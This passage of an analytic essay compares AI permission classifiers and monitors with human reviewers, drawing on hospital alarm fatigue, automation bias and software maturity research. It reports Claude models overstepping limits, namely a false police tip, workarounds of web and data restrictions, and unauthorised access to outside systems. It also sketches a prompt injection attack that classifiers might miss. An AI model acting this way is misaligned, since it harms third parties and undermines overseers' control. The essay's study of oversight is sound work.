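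monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026), in *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, propose a more regular arrangement. Independent evaluators would work inside a developer and test specific claims, for example that its monitors cover every internal use of its models and would detect one that had gone rogue. Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, has announced a pilot with OpenAI. Evaluators inside the company could see private data that outsiders can't, which would make comparison with real use possible. They would also work every day alongside the people whose claims they were testing, so someone else would need to decide whether they keep the job.

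## Whether automated checks catch more than human reviewers

An automated check that misses some cases, or that a determined company can game, may still be better than the people it replaces. In August 2026, Anthropic published a direct comparison between its permission classifier for Claude Code and 1,053 people who were approving the agent's actions by hand.

### One dangerous command per session

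A research vendor hired professional testers to use Claude Code in an environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it was harmless because only the text had changed.

The testers stopped 143 of the commands (13.6%). The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands (89%). Anthropic also reports how often the two disagreed, which is enough to fill in the whole table:

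| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

If a tester had also reviewed everything the classifier allowed, the two together would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than the classifier alone. The testers refused 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked but only 5% of those it missed. The commands that the classifier missed seem to have been harder for people to catch too, though six cases are too few to be sure. A company that keeps routine approval prompts as a backup for a classifier may therefore gain very little.

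The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's refusal rate stayed flat. Fatigue is the obvious explanation, but part of the fall may reflect differences between testers, since those who reached 50 prompts may have been the ones who clicked through fastest.

The comparison has other weaknesses. Anthropic sells Claude Code and published the study to explain why it was making the classifier the default. The testers weren't working on their own code, and a developer whose own database is at risk might read the prompt more carefully. But people usually take more care when they know someone is watching, so it's unclear whether the testers were more or less careful than developers normally are.

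The experiment also measured only misses, not false alarms. The classifier's earlier false alarm rate was 0.4%, so it probably didn't do well by blocking nearly everything, although Anthropic has revised the classifier since. Claude Code's users refuse about 3% of ordinary permission prompts. If the testers behaved similarly, they were more than four times as likely to refuse a dangerous command as a normal one, so they were paying at least some attention to what they approved.

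Even allowing generously for these factors, a gap of 75 percentage points is hard to explain. Willison, who is often sceptical of security claims about AI agents, accepted that asking people to approve every few steps doesn't produce safe behaviour. He also pointed out that the classifier still let through 11% of the dangerous commands.

### Harm in real sessions

Anthropic's second comparison used the flagged sessions of real work from May and June 2026 in which an AI grader had rated the harm. Of these, 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of sessions in auto mode contained a serious harmful action (rated at least 7 out of 10) that the user hadn't explicitly asked for. Auto mode had the lower rate at every severity level Anthropic tested.

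These percentages are shares of flagged sessions, so they depend on how many sessions the safety systems flag. Suppose six of 10,000 manual sessions and six of 10,000 auto mode sessions involve serious harm. If the systems flag 100 manual sessions and 250 auto mode sessions, including all six harmful ones in each mode, the shares are 6% and 2.4%, even though serious harm is equally common in both modes.

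Users also choose between manual and auto mode, and Anthropic advises them to review the agent's actions themselves when it changes important live systems. If they follow that advice, manual sessions will include more of the work where mistakes do serious damage. The AI grader may also judge one kind of session less accurately than the other, as graders did when researchers gave office assistants a memory. The result points in the same direction as the experiment, but by itself it would be weak evidence that auto mode is safer.

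The figures on how people used manual approval are more informative. By June 2026, a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off, and 62% of users had at some time used that setting or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, the text commands that control a computer. Almost half of the users of the command-line version had written their own rules for allowing such commands, and most of these rules were broad enough to let the agent run nearly anything. People can't reject a command they are never asked about, so if a quarter of dangerous commands came up in sessions without prompts and people caught 13.6% of the rest, they would have stopped only about 10% of all dangerous commands.

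Users did pay attention to some requests, rejecting 39% of the plans Claude Code presented for approval. Many of those rejections were probably about taste or approach rather than safety. Still, people evidently read a plan that comes up once in a task and affects everything after it, but mostly stop reading requests to run commands by the fortieth one.

### Attacks and ambiguous instructions

The 89% catch rate came from clearly dangerous commands, but attackers try to make their commands look harmless. Over two weeks, Apollo Research inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions, and the classifier missed 12% of them. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information about its surroundings, such as whether a code repository is public, and the miss rate fell to 7%.

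Some of those attacks came from a set that Anthropic never saw. On that set, the revised classifier caught about half of the attacks the earlier version had missed, but missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. A company that retested only the missed attacks after a fix would see the improvement and overlook the new misses.

Anthropic also hired Trajectory Labs to test prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or file that the agent reads. Trajectory Labs tried 72 scenarios ten times each on three Claude models, and none of the attempts succeeded in auto mode. But with all permission checks off, the attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models only 0.09% of the time on average. Because the models resisted almost every attack without the classifier, this test shows very little about what the classifier adds.

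Willison wants more independent confirmation and describes an attack he thinks could still work. In this attack, a software package comes with instructions to download some files before running its tests, and the download tool steals the user's data. Because the user asked to run the tests, a classifier would be unlikely to flag the download.

An action is also hard to judge when the user's instructions don't make clear what is allowed. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested an earlier version of auto mode on deliberately ambiguous tasks and found that it missed most of the unsafe actions, partly because agents could do the damage by editing files that the classifier doesn't review. Anthropic had exempted edits inside a project because developers can inspect and undo them later. That works for ordinary code but less well for a file that controls a live system,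 since the damage may happen before anyone looks.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined in an earlier test, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. For example, a user who says "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) hasn't necessarily agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. Users have an advantage in reviewing such actions because they know what they meant. Anthropic wrote that for someone who carefully approves every action by hand, switching to the classifier was "arguably a regression".

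Both of Anthropic's statements can be true. The classifier is much better than people who see dozens of prompts a day, but it may be worse than a careful person who reads each one. Whether a company's reviewers read carefully depends partly on how often it prompts them.

### Nine real alerts among 509

People respond less to warnings when most of those they see are false or trivial, an effect called *alarm fatigue*. Even a fairly accurate check can cause it when dangerous actions are rare, because most of its warnings will then be false.

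Suppose an AI agent takes 10,000 actions, of which 10 are dangerous. An automated check catches 90% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones. It raises 9 true alerts and about 500 false ones, so fewer than one alert in 50 is real. The table shows what happens if the designers change the check.

| Dangerous actions caught | False alarm rate | True alerts | False alerts | Share of alerts that are correct |
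|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 9 | 500 | 1.8% |
| 100% | 5% | 10 | 500 | 2.0% |
| 90% | 0.4% | 9 | 40 | 18% |
| 70% | 0.4% | 7 | 40 | 15% |

Catching every dangerous action barely changes what the reviewer sees, whereas cutting false alarms makes each alert ten times as likely to be real. Fewer false alarms also mean 47 alerts to review instead of 509, which at three minutes each reduces review time from more than 25 hours to less than two and a half.

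A check that misses fewer dangerous actions can therefore also stop fewer of them if reviewers don't examine its alerts properly. If reviewers properly examine only one in five of 509 alerts, they will stop about two of the ten dangerous actions. If they properly examine nine in ten of the 47 alerts from the last check, they will stop about six, even though that check missed three. Ranking the two checks by the software's miss rate alone would favor the one that stops fewer dangerous actions.

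### Alarms in intensive care

Hospitals have had this problem for decades. For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every alarm from the bedside monitors in five intensive care units in San Francisco for 31 days. They counted more than 2.5 million, most of them silent messages on a screen. Audible alarms averaged 187 per bed per day, or about one every eight minutes.

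Four nurse scientists examined 12,671 alarms for six dangerous heart rhythms, comparing the heart trace with other signals such as blood pressure. They judged 88.8% of the alarms false. One patient, whose heart signal was weak in some sensors, accounted for 45% of the alarms. Even if all of that patient's alarms were false, about 80% of the other patients' alarms must have been false too.

Many true alarms needed no response either. Excluding one patient whose implanted device stopped each episode, there were 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, a dangerously fast heart rhythm. Only 12 were for episodes that lasted the 30 seconds at which guidelines call for treatment. All 12 episodes were life-threatening and occurred in six patients, five of whom died.

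Much of the noise was avoidable. One patient with a persistent irregular heartbeat set off an average of 211 alarms an hour for six days, largely because staff had not raised the threshold for a fast heart rate or silenced an alarm about a condition they already knew about. Staff had switched on the setting that recognises a pacemaker's signal for only a third of patients with pacemakers. The monitors also often signalled that a heart had paused when another sensor on the same patient clearly showed it beating. Drew and colleagues blamed poor settings, patients' conditions and weak algorithms.

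In *Association between exposure to nonactionable physiologic monitor alarms and response time*, Bonafide and colleagues (2015) filmed 36 nurses at a children's hospital over 210 hours, using up to six video cameras in patients' rooms. They timed how long a nurse outside the room took to come or look in after a potentially critical alarm. The table gives the estimated times by how many alarms that needed no action the same patient had set off in the previous two hours.

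| Earlier alarms that needed no action | Intensive care | General ward |
|---|---|---|
| 0–29 | 2.8 minutes | 7.7 minutes |
| 30–79 | 5.3 minutes | 11.5 minutes |
| 80 or more | 8.5 minutes | 15.6 minutes |

Nurses took two to three times as long to respond after the most alarms as after the fewest. The sample was too small to adjust for other differences, such as how busy each nurse was, so fatigue may not fully explain the delay. Some of the delay was sensible, because only 1% of alarms for clinical conditions on the general ward called for any action, and a nurse who ran to all of them would have neglected other patients. But nurses can't tell from the corridor which alarms need action. In 2010 a patient at a well-known American hospital died after repeated alarms for a low heart rate, and none of the staff on duty remembered hearing them.

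People ignore some alarms more than others. HealthExec's *Nurse response times vary with pediatric monitor alarms* covers a later study that Bonafide also led, in which nurses responded to alarms for lethal heart rhythms in 1.2 minutes and to other alarms in 10.4 minutes. Response times also rose 15% with each hour of the nurse's shift.

The best evidence that alarm fatigue doesn't affect all responses equally comes from three Swedish emergency departments. *Alarm Fatigue in the Emergency Department* (Johansson, Johannesson and colleagues, 2025) analysed 396,011 alarms over two months. Staff confirmed half of the most severe alarms within 11 seconds. An extra 100 alarms an hour was associated with a delay of less than a second for these alarms and about 21 seconds for less severe ones.

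Staff confirm an alarm by pressing a button on the monitor, which isn't the same as helping the patient, and Johansson and colleagues couldn't tell which alarms were real. The less severe alarms could also stop on their own, which gave staff less reason to hurry. Even so, the result suggests that people can keep responding to a small class of serious warnings in a very noisy place, provided the warnings sound different and usually deserve a response.

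### Drug warnings that doctors override

Doctors face a version of the permission prompt when they order medicines. If a patient's record lists an allergy to the medicine, the software interrupts the order and asks the doctor to cancel it or give a reason for going ahead. *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions* (Masud, Cimino and Colicchio, 2026) covers all 101,492 such warnings at a large hospital in Alabama in 2023. Doctors and other prescribers overrode 98.9% of them, including 98.5% of the warnings about life-threatening reactions.

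Unlike the Swedish emergency staff, these prescribers hardly distinguished between serious warnings and minor ones. But many of the warnings were probably needless. Only 9.7% concerned the exact drug listed as an allergy, and the rest concerned related drugs. In 70% of cases the patient had received the drug before, and in 52% they had received it after the allergy was recorded. Masud and colleagues think the hospital could perhaps safely suppress 50% to 70% of the warnings. But they didn't check whether the overridden warnings led to harm, and a patient who once received a drug may not have tolerated it well.

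The override rate doesn't show whether prescribers recognised that the warnings were wrong or had stopped reading them. In informal conversations at the hospital, doctors said they could see a false warning coming and would pick a meaningless reason to dismiss it, which suggests that some had stopped reading.

Telling good overrides from bad ones requires someone to go back through the patients' records. *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (Poly, Islam and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 23 studies of drug warnings, in which clinicians overrode between 46% and 96% of the warnings. In every study that assessed overrides of allergy warnings, reviewers judged at least 63% of them appropriate. For drug interaction warnings, the share judged appropriate ranged from 0% to 95%.

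### What wears people out

A company that wants people to keep responding to warnings needs to know whether they stop because they tire of them over time or because they receive too many at once. Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) compared the two explanations in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, using records from 112 primary care clinicians around New York. The data included almost 1.3 million reminders about recommended care, such as a vaccine that was due.

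With each extra reminder per visit, clinicians became 30% less likely to accept a given reminder. At that rate, a clinician who received three more per visit than a colleague would be about a third as likely to accept each one. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that the clinician had already seen for the same patient that year.

The number of patients a clinician saw made no clear difference to how often they accepted reminders. Ancker and colleagues also followed six newly introduced reminders and found no pattern of falling acceptance as the reminders got older. Because the study compared clinicians, who differ in many ways, it can't prove that cutting reminders would raise acceptance. But it suggests that a safety team should start by removing duplicates and showing fewer alerts at once. Redesigning an old alert to look new would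 probably do less.

*Lessons from Building Static Analysis Tools at Google* (Sadowski, Aftandilian and colleagues, 2018) describes a week in 2009 when hundreds of engineers reviewed 3,954 warnings from a static analysis tool, which searches code for likely bugs without running it. The engineers thought 44% of the warnings were serious enough to file a bug report, but only 16% of those reviewed led to a fix. Google had earlier put the tool's warnings on a dashboard, but developers seldom visited it.

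Google later moved the warnings into code review, where a developer is already looking at the relevant lines. Any analysis shown there had to keep its "effective false positives" below 10%. Google counted a warning as an effective false positive if the developer did nothing useful after seeing it, even if the warning was technically correct. A safety team could apply the same limit to an AI monitor, which would discourage the monitor's builders from adding alerts merely to catch a few more cases. But the limit would be too strict for rare, catastrophic harms, because a monitor that reliably catches them is worth keeping even if most of its alerts are false alarms.

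The problem looks worse in computer security. In a 2023 Vectra AI survey of 2,000 security analysts, respondents said their teams received an average of 4,484 alerts a day and couldn't deal with two thirds of them. The exact figures deserve caution because they are the analysts' estimates and Vectra sells software that promises to reduce alerts.

### Agreeing with the machine

Fatigue makes people dismiss correct warnings. People can also accept a machine's incorrect verdicts because they don't look for contrary evidence, a tendency called *automation bias*. This bias matters wherever a company has a person sign off on an AI grader's judgement.

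In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 breast X-rays. Each X-ray had a suggested category that the radiologists believed came from an AI system, but the researchers had deliberately made some of the suggestions wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
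| Least experienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Most experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience made almost no difference when the suggestion was correct, but even the most experienced radiologists were right less than half the time when it was wrong. The experiment shows that a human signature adds less protection than it appears to. If safety reviewers behaved like the least experienced radiologists, their sign-off would correct only about one in five of an AI grader's mistakes. The experiment had no group working without suggestions, so it doesn't show whether the suggestions did more good than harm overall.

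A company could reduce the bias by having reviewers record their own verdict before they see the automated grader's. This takes longer because reviewers can't skim, but it would also give the company an independent measurement of how often the grader and the reviewers are each wrong.

### Colonoscopies without the AI

Some researchers worry that people lose skill when they rely on a machine, as Bainbridge predicted for plant operators. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, looked for this effect at four Polish centres that began using AI to spot polyps at the end of 2021. The centres still did some colonoscopies without AI, so the researchers could compare doctors' unaided performance before and after they got used to it.

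In the three months before doctors began using the AI, they found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 patients (28.4%). In the three months after, they found one in 145 of 648 patients (22.4%) during colonoscopies done without the AI. Each doctor had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

A fall of six percentage points in three months is alarming, but the study wasn't a randomised trial. The centres did considerably more colonoscopies in the second period, so tiredness or hurry could account for some of the fall, and the patients who had unaided colonoscopies may have differed from earlier ones. Skills built over thousands of procedures would also be surprisingly quick to fade. The doctors may instead have become less watchful, perhaps because they expected a prompt that never came. If so, they might recover quickly once they got used to working alone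 again. Missed growths are equally bad for patients in either case, but the study can't distinguish lost skill from lost attention.

### Mammograms with fewer readings

The Swedish MASAI trial tested AI in breast screening and had a much better result. Normally two radiologists read every mammogram. The trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women either to this standard procedure or to screening with AI support. In the AI group, software rated each mammogram's cancer risk from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those rated 1 to 9, and two read those rated 10. The software also marked suspicious areas on the riskier images.

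In the trial's screening results (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), the AI group needed 44% fewer readings. Radiologists still found more cancers in that group, 338 among 53,043 women (6.4 per 1,000), compared with 262 among 52,872 (5.0 per 1,000) in the other group. The false alarm rate was about the same, at 1.5% in the AI group and 1.4% in the other.

Finding more cancers doesn't prove that a screening programme misses fewer dangerous ones, because some of the extra cancers might never have caused harm. The researchers therefore also counted *interval cancers*, which are diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening is due. In the final results, published in *The Lancet* in January 2026, there were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 1.76 without. The difference could be due to chance, but the results give good reason to think that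 halving the number of readings for many scans didn't lead to more missed cancers.

MASAI is stronger evidence than the Polish study because it randomly assigned women to screening with or without AI support. But MASAI measured how well radiologists did with the software, while the Polish researchers measured how well doctors did without it. A hospital could have excellent results with AI support for years while its radiologists became worse at reading mammograms without it.

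The division of work also helps explain why MASAI went well. A radiologist still read every image, so the staff kept seeing normal mammograms and could catch cancers in images that the software had rated low-risk. The software's ratings were used to choose which images a second radiologist would read. A safety team that lets an AI grader pass 98% of conversations without a human reader also saves labour, but it lacks the safeguard of having a person read every case.

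### Which jobs the machine did better

In these studies, automation helped most clearly with *running* a check. The permission classifier performed as well after 50 commands as at the start, and a bedside monitor runs all night. No group of people in any of the studies could match that. But constant checking also led to 187 audible alarms per bed per day in a hospital.

Results for *judging* depended on whom the machine replaced and what it had to judge. The classifier was far better than people clicking through prompts when the danger was plain from the command, but much less reliable when the answer depended on what the user had meant. The heart monitors were inaccurate enough that nurses had good reason to doubt them. In MASAI, radiologists working with software judged better than two radiologists working without it, but Dratsch and colleagues found that a wrong suggestion can make a good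 radiologist less accurate.

The designs differed most in how they *acted*. The heart monitors and drug warnings sent a stream of mostly useless alerts to people, who slowed down or clicked past them. Auto mode blocks the command itself. When it is wrong, the agent usually retries in a safer way, so most false alarms use a little computing time and never reach a person. That works because blocking one command does little harm and is easy to reverse. A nurse's monitor can't safely stop a drug infusion every time a sensor slips, and a bank might not want software to cut off a customer in the middle of a loan application.

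The clearest harm was to the performance of the people still working alongside the automation. They responded more slowly after many false alarms, followed wrong suggestions, and, in the Polish centres, found fewer growths once the software was switched off. Testing the software alone would not reveal these effects.

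## Whether higher maturity scores go with fewer failures

Researchers can measure what a single check misses and how people behave around it. A maturity level summarises dozens of practices, so researchers need to measure whether organisations at higher levels later have fewer failures. Software researchers have studied this since the 1990s, but there is almost no such research on AI frameworks.

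### Software defects and the five levels

The best-known study is *Effects of Process Maturity on Quality, Cycle Time, and Effort in Software Product Development*, by Harter, Krishnan and Slaughter (2000). They analysed 30 software products that one large IT company built while moving up the five-level maturity scale. After allowing for differences such as size and complexity, they found a 1% rise in maturity went with a rise of about 1.6% in quality, measured as lines of code per defect. If that held over a whole step, moving from level 2 to level 3 would cut defects per line by nearly half. Higher maturity took extra work, but having fewer defects to fix saved more.

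Motorola had similar results. Diaz and Sligo (1997), in *How Software Process Improvement Helped Motorola*, compared 34 projects in one division. Projects had 890 defects per million lines of code (converted to a common unit) at level 2, 411 at level 3, 205 at level 4 and 126 at level 5.

In *Does Software Process Improvement Reduce the Severity of Defects?*, Harter, Kemerer and Slaughter (2012) used 7,545 defects from one software company to test whether a better process removes only the easy bugs. They found that defects were less likely to be severe when the process was more mature. The benefit was larger for big or complex systems and smaller when the requirements were unclear. That last result is a reason for caution about AI, since people often can't specify in advance everything a chatbot should refuse to do.

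These differences are large, but a company that moves up the maturity levels usually changes in other ways too. Over several years its staff gain experience, its tools improve and it learns what its customers want. At Motorola, managers may have found it easier to reach level 5 on projects that were already going well. None of the studies randomly assigned projects to levels, so they can't separate the effect of maturity from these other causes.

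Organisations at the same level also differ a great deal. *Software Effort, Quality, and Cycle Time* (Agrawal and Chari, 2007) studied 37 projects at four organisations, all at level 5. Its best model, which relied mainly on software size, still misjudged the number of defects by about 49% on average, and an insurer who knew only that a client was at level 5 would have even less information than the model used.

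These studies also don't support a bonus for automation. A level in the 1980s ladder covers planning, training, documentation and human code review as well as measurement, so the fall in defects could have come entirely from the manual practices.

### What DORA's surveys found

DORA (DevOps Research and Assessment), a research programme now at Google Cloud, comes closer to studying automation itself. It surveys software professionals about their teams' practices and about four results: how often the teams release software, how long a change takes to reach users, what share of changes cause a failure, and how quickly the teams recover from a failure.

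Forsgren, Humble and Kim (2018) summarised the early surveys, with more than 23,000 responses, in *Accelerate*. Teams performed better when their automated tests were reliable and developers wrote and maintained the tests themselves. Automated tests that came mainly from a separate testing department or an outside contractor did not correlate with performance. A framework that gives a point for any automated test would score both kinds the same. *Accelerate* also covers one manual check, the approval of changes by an outside manager or committee. Teams that needed this approval were slower, and their changes failed just as often as other teams' changes.

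"Performance" in those analyses meant speed of release and recovery. Forsgren and colleagues left out the share of changes that failed because, although it moved in the same direction, it didn't fit the combined measure statistically. Faster releases also don't always go with fewer failures. In DORA's 2024 survey, "high" performers reported that 20% of their changes failed, while the "medium" group, which released less often, reported 10%.

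DORA later estimated, in 2024, that a 25% increase in AI adoption went with a 1.5% fall in the amount of software teams delivered and a 7.2% fall in stability. In its 2025 survey of nearly 5,000 people, teams that used more AI delivered more, but their releases were still less stable. DORA attributes the instability to AI producing more changes than weak testing and review can handle, and it names strong automated testing as one of the safeguards. This explanation is plausible, but automated testing isn't among the seven practices that DORA lists in its 2025 model as strengthening the benefits of AI.

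All of these figures come from people describing their own teams. A developer who is proud of the team may overstate both the quality of its tests and the stability of its releases, which would produce a correlation even if the tests had no effect. Having fewer failures could also lead to better testing, because a team that spends less time fixing failures has more time to write tests. Finally, a failed change usually means an outage or a bug that somebody noticed, and a chatbot can give bad loan advice for months without going down or anyone noticing the problem.

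### How researchers have tested the AI frameworks

In October 2026, Naik and colleagues reviewed maturity and governance models for AI agents while developing their own. One model they reviewed, from *The AI Codebase Maturity Model* (Anderson, 2026), is for software projects that use AI to write code and is based on Anderson's own project. The table shows the evidence Naik and colleagues found for several of the models.

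| Framework | Evidence behind it |
|---|---|
| Agentic AI Governance Maturity Model | Simulation only |
| AI-ZTMM, on how well an organisation controls its agents | Expert review and a comparison with known attacks; no organisation has applied it yet |
| AI Codebase Maturity Model | One practitioner's report on four months of work |
| AdversLLM, on security practices | A comparison of two companies |
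| A six-level scale for companies | Interviews at 12 companies |
| SANS AI Security Maturity Model | No peer-reviewed validation |

None of this evidence compares failures at organisations at different maturity levels. Naik and colleagues say they chose their own model's weights and thresholds by judgement and haven't calibrated any of them against outcomes, and they warn against using a maturity level to predict incidents.

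They also found that none of the agent models they examined reports how consistently assessors assign its levels. This matters because an unreliable score can't predict much. When AI judges rated the same evidence twice under Naik and colleagues' model, 27 of 30 agents got the same level. When the selection of files changed as well, only 11 of 22 did. Errors of this kind hide real relationships:

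measured correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the score × reliability of the incident count)

If the true correlation between maturity and incidents were −0.5, and the measures of both had a reliability of 0.5, a study would find a correlation of only about −0.25. A weak result could therefore mean that maturity matters little or that the assessors measured it badly.

Anderson's report can establish little because it covers only one project. He built a software dashboard with AI coding agents and moved it through six levels in about three months. At the top level, agents write, approve and merge changes without waiting for a person. Merged changes rose from 16 a day to 81, and he counted no production incidents from automated fixes in the first week of full autonomy. He believes this validates the tests and other safeguards built at the lower levels.

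That week included a little over 20 automatic merges. With no incidents in 20 merges, the true incident rate could still plausibly be as high as 14%. Anderson also designed the framework, built the system and counted the incidents himself. The project passed through the levels in order, so each higher level also came in a later month, when the project had more code and more tests.

His setbacks are more informative than his totals, since the project would have kept its maturity level through all of them. One automated test passed only 85% of the time because of a timing fault, so it blocked good changes at random until he spent three days fixing it. At level 5, he sometimes woke to find that every agent had been idle for hours because its schedule had silently broken.

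The system also learned to stop raising issues in categories where he rejected most of the proposed fixes, such as one where he had accepted 11 and rejected 129. This saved effort, but it would also reduce the number of recorded problems without improving the software.

### Simulated hospitals

Some researchers have used simulation because there are no real data. *Agentic AI Governance and Lifecycle Management in Healthcare* (Prakash, Lind and Sisodia, 2026) presents UALM, a framework for hospitals that use many AI agents. UALM has its own maturity levels, and much of it is automation, such as software that blocks forbidden actions and cancels a retired agent's passwords.

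The researchers simulated three hospitals over six months under four conditions: no governance, a simple register of agents, a basic version of NIST's general AI risk framework, and UALM. In each simulated month, the program randomly generated events, such as an agent reading more patient data than it needed, and determined whether the hospital's governance caught them. The researchers ran each combination of hospital and condition 1,000 times. By the sixth month, the medium-sized hospital had 0.12 incidents per agent per month under UALM and 0.24 under the basic NIST version.

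Most of this result follows from the researchers' assumptions. They set UALM's detection rate at 78% to 92%, depending on the type of event, and the NIST version's at 25% to 50%. They also assumed that UALM would work at 50% of its full effectiveness in the first month and 97% in the sixth, with an average of 78% over the six months. Multiplying 78% and 92% by that average gives detection rates of 61% and 72%, close to the simulation's "observed" rates of 62% to 74%. The observed rates are probably slightly higher because the hospitals have more agents in the later months, when detection is better.

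Running the program 1,000 times makes the calculation more precise but doesn't test the assumptions. All 105 statistical comparisons were significant, and a million runs would make them more significant. If UALM would catch only 40% of events in a real hospital, that could not be discovered by running the program more times.

When Prakash and colleagues changed how often events happened and how fast the number of agents grew, UALM still reduced incidents by 56% to 63% compared with no governance. But when they assumed that its effectiveness stalled at about 74%, incidents rose from 0.111 to 0.186 per agent per month. The benefit therefore depends heavily on how well the controls work, which a hospital would want to find out.

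Only hospitals with UALM reached maturity level 2, in 18% to 21% of runs, and Prakash and colleagues treat this as evidence that the levels distinguish good governance from bad. But one of the seven requirements for level 2 is an incident rate of at most 0.10 per agent per month, so hospitals at that level would have fewer incidents than many others even if the other six requirements did nothing for safety.

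Prakash and colleagues describe their results as projections and note that no data exist from hospitals using UALM. A simulation like theirs can still help a hospital plan. For example, incidents rose about 2.8 times during simulated outages of the central control system, which is a reason to measure what happens when that system fails.

### A false tip to the Philadelphia police

Real incidents don't have this problem because nobody has to assume them. Anthropic, which uses automated evaluations, AI graders and permission classifiers on a large scale, described several in *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026). It reported that Claude models had run commands on an outside server through a software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, and worked around restrictions on data and web access. The company judged that the cases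 it had found had minimal real-world impact.

In one test, Claude Haiku 4.5 had to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. On 18 July it reached a page about an unsolved murder and used the police tip form to claim that it had seen someone matching the description, though the page gave no description. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, make purchases or enter personal data, but hadn't ruled out submitting forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). Anthropic discovered the tip 72 days later, on 28 September, and told the police on 7 or 8 October, a delay the police called "unacceptable".

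The harm was small because the tip had been marked as spam and never reached investigators. The police didn't know about it until Anthropic told them, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

Like the break-in at Hugging Face, this case shows that extensive automation isn't enough to prevent a failure or find it quickly. A person approving each form would probably have questioned a murder tip, but might have approved it without reading closely if there were hundreds of forms.

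The report doesn't show whether such failures are common. Rijo (2026) points out in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds* that the report omits the number of incidents, the number of transcripts reviewed and the share of runs affected. Fifty incidents in 1,000 runs would be alarming, but the same number in 50 million would suggest that the controls nearly always worked. There is also no similar company with less automation to compare Anthropic with.

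The number of known incidents also depends on how hard a company looks. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers more serious cases, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. An automated search of about 141,000 transcripts had found three incidents. In August, staff preparing material for METR came across a set of transcripts that the search had missed, which contained a fourth incident, from January.

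Anthropic then searched 481 million transcripts with software and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the software flagged. This review found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Reading the flagged transcripts at one minute each would have taken a person about 85 working years, so a search of this size was practical only with automation. But the search that missed the fourth incident was also automated.

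A company that searches thoroughly for incidents can look worse than one that doesn't. Suppose one company has 10 incidents in a year and finds eight, while another has 20 and finds four. If both publish the number they find, the second will look twice as safe, even though it had twice as many incidents. If automation improves detection, more automated companies may report more incidents even when they have fewer.

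Anthropic has switched off live internet access in its internal evaluations until it confirms that its new monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. When Anthropic tested the new tools, they blocked every case in the October report. Anthropic already knew about those cases, so the test is only weak evidence that the tools would block cases it hasn't found.

### A study that would answer the question

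Naik and colleagues propose to validate their own model by testing whether agents with higher scores fail less often when researchers deliberately cause tool and network faults. They would count a correlation as meaningful only if it is at least 0.3 in size, and they would need about 85 agents to detect one that weak reliably. They would also attack agents with equal scores and compare those that meet the model's safety requirements with those that don't, looking for a difference of at least 10 percentage points in violations. Setting these thresholds in advance stops researchers from presenting a trivial difference as a success.

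These would be failures in tests, though, not in real use. To find out whether scores predict real incidents, researchers could follow several hundred teams that run AI agents. An assessor would score every team at the start and seal the scores, because an assessor who has heard about a data leak may score that team lower.

The assessor should record each item separately so that researchers can calculate every team's score with and without extra points for automation. If the scores with the extra points predicted incidents no better, those points would add no useful information. This comparison takes little effort because nobody has to change how they work.

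People who don't know the teams' maturity scores would count the incidents. They would read the same number of randomly chosen transcripts from each team, apply one definition of an incident and report the rate per 1,000 tasks. Teams with better monitoring would then not look worse just because they find more incidents.

Even an accurate prediction wouldn't prove that automation prevents incidents, because well-run teams may simply automate more. To separate the two, researchers would have to assign teams at random, keep their other practices as similar as possible, and give every team the same safety check:

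| | Nobody tests the check | Staff plant faults and fix what the check misses |
|---|---|---|
| People run the check and judge the results | Group A | Group B |
| Software runs the check and judges the results | Group C | Group D |

If group C had fewer incidents than group A, automation would deserve credit by itself. If C did no better than A, but D did better than both B and C, automation would help only after testing. If B did as well as D, and both did better than A and C, the testing would matter but the choice between people and software would not. More incidents in C than in A would support the critics. Because the critics also expect reviewers to lose their skills slowly, the study should run for at least two years and end with a period without the software.

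Such a study is feasible for common failures but not for rare ones. The number of teams needed in each group, for an 80% chance of detecting a real difference in one year, is roughly:

teams per group = 7.84 × (first rate + second rate) ÷ (first rate − second rate)²

If automation cut incidents by 30%, from 2 per team per year to 1.4, the researchers would need about 74 teams in each group to detect the change, or more if teams differed widely. To detect a 30% cut in serious incidents, from 0.05 per team per year to 0.035, they would need nearly 3,000 teams in each group. They would therefore have to count mostly minor failures, then use records from many more organisations to check whether teams with few minor failures also have few serious ones.
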